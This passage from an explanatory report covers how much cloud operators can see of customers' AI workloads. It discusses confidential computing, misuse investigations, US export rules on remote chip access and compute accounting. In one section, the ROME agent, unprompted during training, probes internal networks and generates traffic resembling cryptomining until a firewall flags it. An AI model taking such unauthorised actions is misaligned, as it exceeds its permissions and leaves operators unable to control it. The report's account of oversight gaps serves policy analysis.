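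In principle, the same layer could send its results to an inspector the tenant had agreed to admit, though Qu and colleagues don't propose this. The inspector would still have to bridge the semantic gap, and this design doesn't read AI chips.

### Extending the protection to AI chips

Encrypting main memory does little for an AI company if its weights sit unprotected on the AI chip. NVIDIA began to address this with its H100, which can encrypt all traffic between it and the CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that this still leaves the H100's own memory and the direct NVLink connections between chips unencrypted. At the time, Azure and Google Cloud were the only operators offering H100s in this mode for production use.

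NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, closes both gaps. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the weights, users' prompts and generated text in main memory, on the way to the chip, in the chip's memory and on the links between chips. The chip releases its encryption keys only after attestation succeeds.

Blackwell also makes confidential mode more practical for operators that want to divide up a server. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), operators of the older Hopper chips, such as the H100, had to give a whole connected group of chips to one tenant. On the Blackwell B300, they can split the group into confidential sets of one, two, four or eight. How much confidential mode slows a workload depends on what the workload does. On Hopper, inference that was mostly calculation ran at close to normal speed, while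 workloads that moved a lot of data between processor and chip slowed down more.

Tenants who use NVIDIA's confidential computing still have to trust the company. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They had to piece together how it works, and they reported the security problems they found to NVIDIA.

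### What encryption leaves visible

The operator of a confidential VM still has to run it. *The Serialized Bridge* notes that the host starts each confidential VM, assigns its chips and, on the B300, manages the switches that connect them. The operator therefore knows how large the VM is and how long it runs. The operator also supplies the electricity and carries the network traffic, and can measure both without decrypting anything.

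| What the operator might want to see | Ordinary VM with passthrough | Confidential VM with confidential AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of main memory | Readable, if the operator has built a way to read it | Protected |
| Data passing between processor and AI chip | Readable by the hypervisor | Encrypted |
| Contents of the AI chip's memory | Hard to read without the tenant's help | Encrypted on Blackwell, not on the H100 |
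| Number of chips and amount of memory | Visible | Visible |
| Start time, end time and pauses | Visible | Visible |
| Power draw of the server | Visible | Visible |
| Amount and timing of network traffic | Visible | Visible |

For the customer with 64 chips, the operator could still count the chip-hours, chart power use over the month, and see when bursts of traffic passed between the machines. It would have no direct view of the code, the model or the training data. It could also still switch the machine off. Qu and colleagues mention that a hostile hypervisor can keep a confidential VM from running, though this doesn't reveal the VM's contents.

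### Would customers accept narrow scanning?

Operators can't see inside running virtual machines partly because customers pay for that protection. AWS says that protection from the cloud operator is the part of confidential computing that customers most often name as their key concern. AI companies have particular reasons to want it, since a model's weights may have been very expensive to train and users' prompts can contain personal or commercial secrets. An operator that started reading its customers' memory would withdraw a feature that it and its competitors advertise, and might lose some of its best customers.

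But other customers pay Google to scan their memory, which suggests that scanning can be compatible with privacy. If a program only compares memory with a list of known mining software, no person needs to read the contents, and the scan reveals very little about customers who aren't mining. On this view, an operator could search for a few forbidden AI workloads in the same way without intruding on other customers.

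This is a good argument in the case of cryptocurrency mining, where the customer is usually the victim. An intruder is running up the customer's bill, so the customer wants to know, and Google can safely let it turn the scanner off. In AI oversight, the customer may be the suspect, and would then turn the scanner off or rent a confidential VM or a bare-metal server. To prevent that, a regulator would have to restrict those products for large AI customers, including honest ones that bought them to protect their model weights.

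It's also hard to say what the scanner should look for. It can recognise mining programs because they perform a few well-known calculations with distinctive numbers in them. But somebody training a dangerous model would probably use PyTorch, as many people training harmless ones do. If a customer has rented 64 AI chips, the operator learns almost nothing new by finding PyTorch in the memory of the customer's virtual machine. To learn more, it would have to examine the model's size, the training data and the code, which would no longer be a narrow search.

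Searching for one particular model is more promising. A developer whose weights had been stolen could give operators a set of statistics about them, and the operators could look for a match without learning much about other models. The results in *GPUBreach* suggest that these statistics might still identify the model after fine-tuning. However, operators would first need a reliable way to read the memory of AI chips, and the thief could still avoid the search by renting a confidential machine.

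Even a narrow search of a VM's memory requires broad access to it. Google's scanner takes the memory's contents as input, and the rules Google applies to them keep the search narrow. Google can change those rules, and a customer has no obvious way to check which ones are in use. Customers who trust Google may find this reasonable, and those who don't can buy a Confidential VM from Google.

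## How have operators found out about misuse of their machines?

Operators rarely disclose how they discovered misuse of their machines. In a few recent cases, though, enough is public to show which records they had and who noticed the problem first.

### Phone calls on Azure

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone calls it had intercepted in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the intelligence unit responsible had allegedly stored calls there since 2022, in a system that recorded millions a day. Leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though not all of it necessarily came from that unit.

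Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli Ministry of Defense once, after complaints from employees and the public. In May 2025 it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. These limits don't explain why the review missed the phone calls, because the data in the Guardian's story was in Microsoft's own data centres.

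A second review began on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the story and had switched off some of the ministry's storage and AI services. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any of the ministry's files. The records included information about how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

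A storage bill can show how many terabytes a customer keeps and in which country, but not whether the files are phone calls or satellite photographs. If the storage began in 2022, Microsoft had presumably been billing for it for about three years before the Guardian reported what the files were for. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's outside sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

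"Could not" here means that Microsoft had promised not to read the files. Smith didn't say whether the company was technically able to read them.

Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the findings hadn't changed and that nobody working on the investigation had looked at the ministry's content. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was within the rules. The company therefore disabled services for a government customer without ever confirming what was in the files. An operator can suspend a service with less proof than a court would want, and it can leave the customer to make the case for restoring it.

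Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the records showed. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. The subsidiary's head and several other managers have since left.

Microsoft's remedies fit a problem of this kind. They include stricter checks before the company signs national-security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) also mentions changes to how the company oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. None of the announced steps involves collecting more data from the machines.

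Cutting off the service may also have done little to stop the activity. The Guardian later reported that the data seemed to have left the Netherlands soon after its story appeared, and its sources said the unit planned to move the data to AWS.

### Miners on stolen accounts

Mining a cryptocurrency means performing huge numbers of calculations in return for digital coins. The coins are often worth less than the cost of renting the computers, so criminals like to mine on other people's accounts. In its first Threat Horizons report, which is now several years old, Google said that 86% of the compromised machines it examined on its cloud were mining. Digital Money Box's *Google Alerts Users About Malicious Actors Using Cloud for Cryptocurrency Mining* repeats the figure.

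Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that intruders were after data in 73% of the cloud incidents that Google's security consultants handled in the second half of 2025. This looks very different from the older figure, which counted hijacked machines on Google's own cloud. But we can't conclude that mining has become rare, because the new figure covers only incidents, on several companies' clouds, that were serious enough for the victim to call in consultants. A victim who finds a mining program may just delete it. The same report describes attackers installing miners within about 48 hours after a flaw in a popular web framework was announced.

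AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes in detail how AWS noticed a mining campaign that began on 2 November 2025. The attackers had stolen login credentials with almost full administrator powers. They first asked AWS how many machines each account was allowed to rent, then sent trial requests using an option that checks whether a request would succeed but doesn't start anything. Their miners were running within ten minutes of the break-in.

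The attackers also set up 14 groups of virtual machines, each meant to start with 20 machines and able to grow to 999, for a total of 280 at first and almost 14,000 at most, if the account's limits had allowed it. They configured some of the groups to use GPU machines. They then turned on a setting that protects machines from accidental deletion, so the owners had to turn it off before they could remove the miners.

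AWS's engineers identified the campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts, whereas one customer would have seen only a single break-in. Automated warnings also reported logins from an unusual network and location, and requests that didn't fit the account's normal use. The machines had also contacted internet addresses that AWS already associated with mining.

Much of this evidence comes from logs of customers' requests to the cloud's control system, such as requests to start a machine or create a user. These logs have little to do with the workload itself. The operator must receive each request in order to carry it out, so it can log requests even if the machine is bare metal or its memory is encrypted. AWS recommends that customers also install an agent that reports which programs are running.

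AWS describes this case in a post that recommends its own detection product, and it doesn't say how many similar campaigns the product missed. Miners are also unusually easy to catch because they normally have to send their results to a known address, and attackers reuse the same scripts on many victims. A company secretly training an AI model on its own paid account would log in from its usual office with its own password and would have no reason to contact a suspicious address.

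### An alarm from a training server

One incident involved ROME, an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as running commands on a computer) described in the technical report *Let It Flow* (2025). Its developers were training it on servers at Alibaba Cloud, the cloud business of the Chinese company Alibaba.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed that its network was badly configured or that somebody had broken in.

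But the violations kept returning at irregular times in several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had issued the commands that led to the traffic, although nobody had asked it to.

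Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected the activity first, but the traffic looked like an ordinary break-in, and the firewall could not distinguish an agent from an intruder. The tenant's team identified the cause from its logs of what the model had done. If the team had ignored the alerts or deleted the logs, Alibaba Cloud would probably have been left with what looked like a hacked server.

The firewall might also have missed an agent that misbehaved without breaking any network rule, for instance by using its chips for a pointless calculation.

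### Looking for Megaspeed's chips

The United States bans the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and US authorities are investigating whether one operator, Megaspeed, sent some there. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out NVIDIA's AI chips, mostly from data centres in Malaysia. It denies wrongdoing. By early December 2026, prosecutors had not charged it, and no authority had publicly established that any of its chips had gone to China.

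The US Commerce Department seems to have noticed first. It opened an investigation in 2024 after it found suspicious activity while monitoring for possible chip diversion, according to a government statement in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person.

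Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a second-hand summary of a Bloomberg investigation, puts Megaspeed's imports between 2023 and November 2025 at 136,000 GPUs worth at least $4.6 billion, based on customs records. More than half of this hardware was from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, but NVIDIA's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centres.

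That gap doesn't prove that any chips went to China, because chips can sit in a warehouse for months while a data centre waits for power or cooling. NVIDIA said it had also inspected warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but it wouldn't say whether the stored chips accounted for the gap. In November 2025 it said that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be", but a month later it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them.

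A year after that, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to US senators that the visiting teams had found no evidence of diversion, but that some equipment was still in boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. NVIDIA's general counsel had stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. This account is hard to reconcile with the confident statement of November 2025, unless NVIDIA saw inside the boxes on a later visit.

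A chip in a box draws no power and sends no readings, so a data centre's monitoring can't find it. Somebody has to open the box, check the serial numbers, and come back later to see whether the chips are still there. Even these checks can fail, and Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions other smuggling cases in which people took chips out of servers after an inspection.

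NVIDIA also has limited knowledge of where its chips end up, because it sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors, server makers and other partners. It was not an independent inspector of Megaspeed, which was a very large buyer of its chips. Jensen Huang also had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which senators raised at the hearing. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that, after the general counsel testified separately, members of Congress told reporters they doubted the rigour of NVIDIA's compliance checks.

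Governments have not settled the matter either. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so the company now needs a licence to obtain US technology. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* quotes the reason as a "significant risk" of diversion. The department can make that judgement without proving that Megaspeed has already diverted chips. The Justice Department's criminal investigation continues.

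By mid-November, after months of investigation, Malaysia still didn't know whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary had sent any chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed had hired a US law firm to count its GPUs but had not disclosed how many it owned. Singapore questioned and released the company's former chief executive. Singapore's prime minister said there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, but the country is still investigating the company.

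All of these inquiries concern where the chips are, not what customers did with them. Megaspeed rented much of its capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. NVIDIA described Megaspeed's services as permitted cloud activity, and the U.S. government didn't tighten its rules on remote access until November 2026. A complete count of the chips would show whether any were missing, but not what Alibaba or anyone else had computed on the rest.

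### How typical are these cases?

In all four cases, the records that first raised suspicion were incomplete, and somebody had to combine them with information from elsewhere. Microsoft had storage bills but needed the Guardian's sources. AWS compared many customers' accounts and had a list of mining addresses. The ROME team matched the firewall's alerts to its own logs. In the Megaspeed case, investigators have import records but, as far as the public knows, no complete count of the chips to compare them with.

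None of the published accounts describes an operator discovering misuse from power readings, chip counters or a customer's memory, but successes with these methods may go unreported. Google's memory scanner presumably finds miners regularly, and Google has little reason to write about each one. An operator that quietly closes a suspicious account has even less reason to publicise it, because its other customers might wonder how closely it watches them.

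These cases became public because journalists had sources, AWS had a product to recommend, researchers were writing a technical report, or a scandal at NVIDIA drew attention to one of its customers. We therefore can't use the cases to estimate how often operators discover misuse themselves and how often they hear about it from outsiders. The cases also exclude misuse that nobody noticed, which may be the largest group.

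The four cases show that a large operator can investigate an important customer and find nothing, then find supporting evidence a few months later because a newspaper told it where to look. They also show that a firewall can detect an AI agent's unauthorised activity before the people training the agent notice it. But none of the cases involves a customer that deliberately disguised an AI training run, so we can learn very little from them about whether an operator would catch one. Operators could improve the evidence by publishing how many large accounts they suspend each year and what first alerted them in each case.

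## What would oversight of AI work require operators to know?

Operators see little of what runs on their machines, and how much that matters depends on what governments want them to find out. If a law bans renting chips to certain companies, an operator needs to know who its customers are. If a law covers AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, the operator also needs to know what those customers are running. In early 2024, Heim and colleagues designed a scheme that would require operators to know both. US law was heading the same way at the time, but has since focused mostly on who the customer is.

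### Four jobs for operators

Heim and colleagues propose that operators secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. They considered whether operators could do each of these jobs with the tools they had in 2024. Their proposal concerns only "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. These take so many chips to train that any one operator will have few customers training them.

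Securing means protecting an AI company's weights, code and data from thieves. Operators already guard their buildings, install security updates on the hardware and run firewalls, while customers look after their own passwords, staff and software. Heim and colleagues think these measures stop most opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part well, but almost certainly not hackers who work for a government. An operator can do most of this work without knowing anything about the workload, and may know less about it if better security includes memory encryption.

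They rate record keeping as highly feasible because operators already do it. Governments could use anonymous totals to track how much computing power AI uses and who gets it. After an accident, investigators could use one customer's records to find out who built the system involved. The operator wouldn't have to analyse anything, and in many cases would hand over records only when it received a warrant or found a violation.

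Verifying what customers declare is more work. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. A customer with a very large cluster says the law doesn't apply because it is training several small models. The operator compares this claim with how the customer has used the machines and reports any mismatch. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, like tax audits, for less risky activities and perhaps continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

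They divide verification into four tasks and reach a different verdict on each:

- Checking a customer's identity is likely to be feasible, if the process is rigorous and covers only customers with large amounts of computing.
- Counting the operations a large workload has used is feasible, and there are several ways to do it.
- Telling large-scale training from large-scale inference is likely to be feasible.
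- Checking a workload's code, data or model is not possible at present unless the operator looks at the customer's content, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable.

Enforcement depends on the same distinction. Operators can easily close an account, and they routinely do. They can also take milder measures, such as stopping a single workload or holding back chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government. But they can't block one particular model while leaving the customer's other work alone, because they would have to recognise the model first. The grounds for enforcement can come from outside sources, such as the police. A newspaper report prompted Microsoft to act over the phone calls on Azure.

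Operators' limited knowledge of customers' code, data and models rules out several of the benefits that Heim and colleagues list. Checking that a developer has followed rules about training data, confirming that a model in use has the right licence, and refusing to run an unlicensed one all normally require the operator to know which data or model the customer is using. Of the tasks in the scheme, operators in 2024 could only identify the customer, measure its computing use, probably recognise a very large training run, and switch it off.

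### What US law asked for in 2023 and 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, gave operators roughly this role. Anyone who owned a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, had to report its existence and location. A cluster would need about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips to reach that computing speed on 16-bit numbers.

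The order also directed the Commerce Department to make US operators report any foreign customer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model on their machines. Heim and colleagues estimate that this would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their full speed. Their estimate looks too high, since an H100's full speed is about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so about 38,000 chips would be enough. Under either estimate, very few customers could have reached the threshold in 2024.

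In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry this out. US operators, and foreign companies reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and find out who really owned it. They would also have had to determine whether a foreign customer was training a model with certain technical properties, and report large training runs to the department. To do this, an operator would have needed some way to tell training from other workloads and to work out how many operations a single run used.

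American developers had to report their own large training runs, their safety test results, and the measures protecting their weights. Heim and colleagues point out that the order didn't explain how anyone would check these reports. They suggest that operators could check them, and that the identity checks should cover American developers too.

None of this lasted. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made the proposed rules final.

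### Renting chips that a company may not buy

The next attempt came from export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules didn't cover cloud computing, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The government reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity sends its customer no chip, software or technology.

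In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would extend the government's powers to cover access to chips through the cloud. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, when the law firm WilmerHale published *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

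BIS went ahead without it and issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Summaries date the rule 15, 16 or 19 November. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule was published and took effect on 19 November. The legal date is therefore 19 November. The rule is "interim final", which means that companies must obey it while the government is still collecting comments.

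The rule mainly concerns data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to restricted companies. "Restricted companies" here means those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

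The duty continues after delivery. If an operator bought its chips lawfully and later starts renting a large number of them to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Operators that were already serving restricted companies on this scale must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

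The threshold is 12 million in "total processing performance", or TPP, summed over all the chips that restricted companies can access. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so an operator passes the threshold of 12 million with its 758th chip. National Law Review (2026) gives the same number, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Rounding the chip's speed to 989 trillion lowers its TPP to 15,824 and raises the number to 759. An operator would need far fewer newer chips, such as 223 of NVIDIA's B300s, or four of the large racks in which NVIDIA sells them.

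TPP measures speed, and the threshold has no minimum period of use. A restricted company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, but one that rents 700 for three years apparently does not. At the 34% of full speed that Heim and colleagues assume, 758 H100s would take more than 12 years to perform the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. The new rule therefore covers many customers who could not train anything close to a frontier model in a reasonable time.

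The customer with 64 chips in the earlier example would be well below the threshold if it used H100s, even if it were a Chinese company renting in Malaysia. But 12 such customers would have 768 chips between them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that it isn't clear whether an operator has to count those chips together. Operators must add up computing across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, so they can't avoid the rule by splitting one customer's chips between two connected buildings.

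### What an operator has to find out

The rule requires data centres and chip suppliers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. A supplier must find out what checks a foreign data centre makes on its own customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

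Under the new rule, an operator may have trouble buying chips if it can't say who owns its customers, but it can still operate without knowing what those customers are computing.

The rule does concern the workload in two places. The restriction also covers an unrestricted customer that trains or helps to train AI models for a restricted company, or supplies models to one. Suppose a Singaporean AI company rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand, and some of the businesses paying to use its model are Chinese. The AI company knows who those businesses are, but the operator would have to ask. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may need to change their contracts to get this information, and that the AI companies may then have to change theirs with their own customers.

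The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, according to the rule as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A system that generates new text or images doesn't qualify. The supplier has to report the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it has made, according to the law firm Katten in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten also warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption where it says that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

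The word "exclusively" makes the rule hard to apply. A Chinese shopping company might use its rented chips for product suggestions during the day and train a language model on them at night. The chips and the bill would look the same as an honest customer's, so the operator would need to recognise the type of task, and the rule gives it no obvious way to do that. Katten advises companies to have customers state what they will use the machines for, and to write audit and termination rights into their contracts. An operator that follows this advice will mostly rely on its customers' word.

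### Gaps and doubts

National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't apply to chips in US data centres, because nobody has exported them. So the rule apparently doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting 758 H100s in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have made US operators check that kind of customer.

Lawyers also disagree with BIS about which past arrangements needed a licence. BIS now says that an older rule already required one in some of these cases, for example where a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing. It encourages companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". An operator that wants to know whether it broke the older rule would have to work out each customer's share of its computing over several years, which it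 could probably do from old invoices.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, but then issued the rule without that change. If a court agreed with WilmerHale, operators might be left with few federal duties to investigate who rents their AI chips.

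### Rules about chips and rules in other countries

As introduced in May 2025, another American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. Such checks might have helped investigators looking for Megaspeed's hardware, but a chip's location doesn't show who is renting it or what it is computing.

The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, their incoming and outgoing data traffic and how much data they store. Heim and colleagues mention this as an environmental measure. The figures cover a whole data centre, so they reveal little about any one tenant. The EU's AI Act regulates the most powerful models, but its duties fall mainly on the companies that develop and supply them. Heim and colleagues complained in 2024 that both the AI Act and Biden's order lacked practical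 ways to catch violations, such as random inspections.

They also list China among the countries that were trying to impose reporting duties on AI companies or operators. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Some Chinese data centres also have duties under American law. A US rule of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, allows certain chip exports to China on condition that the buyer screens its customers and prevents forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. American officials would presumably struggle to check whether a data centre in China was complying.

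Malaysia may go further than the EU in one respect. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An official with both numbers could notice a data centre that had imported far more GPUs than its power use could account for.

### Demands and practice compared

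The table sets the two American approaches beside what an operator can establish about a customer without reading its content.

| Question | US order and proposed rules, 2023–24 | US rule of November 2026 | What operators can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the workload? | Identity and real owners of every foreign customer | Whether people in restricted countries own or control the customer, and whether it trains or supplies models for companies there | Name and payment details; real owners only with further investigation |
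| How much computing does it use? | Whether a foreign customer's training run exceeds 10^26 operations | Whether restricted companies have access to more than 12 million TPP | Number of chips and hours, from billing records; the share of each workload is harder |
| What type of task is it? | Whether a foreign customer is training a large model | Whether it is only a recommender system, if a supplier claims the exemption | The customer's statement, and inferences from power, traffic and chip readings |
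| Which code, model and data does it use? | Nothing from operators; developers had to report some models trained mainly on biological sequences | No general duty | Almost nothing, unless the customer shares it |
| What is it for? | Whether a foreign customer had repeatedly used the service for cyberattacks, as grounds for restricting its account | No general duty beyond the recommender exemption | The customer's statement |

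The 2026 rule relies much more on information operators already have than the 2024 proposal did. An operator can calculate TPP from a list of the chips it has assigned, without knowing how the customer divided them among jobs. Ownership is harder to determine, but other industries have long investigated it. The drawback is that the rule treats all large customers from China much alike, whether they are training a model for the army or simulating the weather, and officials have to tell them apart when reviewing licence applications.

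### Objections and the comparison with banks

Heim and colleagues answer most objections to their scheme by pointing out how few customers it would affect. On privacy, they say that it would cover companies running enormous workloads, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect information about people much more strictly than information about companies. This reply is reasonable for a scheme limited to frontier models, but it doesn't apply to the 2024 proposal, which would have required identity checks on all foreign customers, including someone renting a small virtual machine for a website. Heim and colleagues note that critics attacked that proposal as bad for privacy and ineffective against cyberattacks, and they don't defend it.

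Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because large AI companies have them. Even without seeing code or data, a competitor could tell from the number of chips a company uses and the hours they run when it had started training its next model. The operator may itself be a competitor. Google develops its own AI models and also rents machines to Anthropic, so a law that made Google study its tenants' workloads would make it study a rival's. Heim and colleagues would limit how operators collect, store and use such readings. They also hope that confidential computing will eventually let a customer prove one fact about a workload without revealing the rest. They expect the scheme to have little effect on competition because it is narrow, but they leave a proper analysis to others.

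The cost also depends on how many customers a rule covers. Heim and colleagues consider workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and data that operators mostly collect already. A few extra checks would add little to the cost of such workloads. The 2026 rule has a much lower threshold, and operators must find out which customers count as restricted companies to apply it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks companies will need a reliable way to measure TPP across their entire customer base and expects the rule to be onerous in practice.

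Customers might also move to a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues accept this objection more readily than the others, and say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The 2026 rule deals with part of the problem by attaching the duty to the chip. A Chinese company that leaves a Malaysian operator for one in Norway will face the same restriction if the Norwegian operator uses advanced chips that US export rules cover. The company can still turn to Chinese chips, or to operators that ignore American law.

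Heim and colleagues compare operators with other companies that already help governments enforce rules, to show that such a scheme could work. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding. Banks must verify customers' identities, keep records, and act against money laundering, and they can ask a customer to explain a strange payment. Far fewer companies can supply computing for frontier AI than can open a bank account, so a regulator would have fewer to supervise.

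The comparison is convincing for identity checks, but much less so for workloads. A bank processes the payment itself, so it knows the amount, the sender and the receiving account. It may not know what the payment is for, but it has a record of the transaction the law covers. An operator's equivalent record shows how many chips a customer had and for how many hours. If the law covers training a certain kind of model, the operator has to infer from that record, and from any readings it takes, whether such training happened.

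Criminals avoid automatic bank reports by splitting a large payment into several that each fall below the reporting threshold. A restricted company could likewise rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, and each rental would apparently be below the limit. Heim and colleagues want operators to report in a standard form so that somebody can add up a customer's use across all of them. Adding it up would require a regulator to collect the figures and the customer to use the same name each time.

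## Can an operator tell how much computing went into one AI model?

An operator can tell from a customer's bill how much computing the customer had available. To work out how much went into one model, the operator also has to estimate how much of that computing the customer used and what share of that use was for the model.

Heim and colleagues call estimates of this kind compute accounting. The basic formula is a multiplication:

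operations used = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of peak achieved × time in use

Billing records show the number and type of chips used and for how long. The operator can look up the peak speed for that type of chip, although it differs by number format. The records don't show what fraction of the peak the chips achieved, so the operator has to measure it or assume a value. Chips run below their peak partly because they wait for data and because some calculations can't start until others finish. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says the fraction is usually 20% to 60% when training language models.

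### A run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, and achieves 40% of it. It then performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. To reach 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's rescinded order, a customer needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 90 days on 32,000 chips.

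The operator has to work in the other direction, from knowing that the customer had 32,000 chips for 90 days to estimating how many operations the chips performed. The table gives that number for three achieved fractions and two number formats, assuming that the chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

| Fraction of peak achieved | Operations in 90 days, 16-bit | Days to reach 10^26, 16-bit | Operations in 90 days, 8-bit | Days to reach 10^26, 8-bit |
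|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 × 10^25 | 121 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 60 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 90 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 45 |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 72 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 36 |

The bill is the same in all six cases. With 16-bit numbers, the customer stays below the threshold at 30% and passes it with 18 days to spare at 50%.

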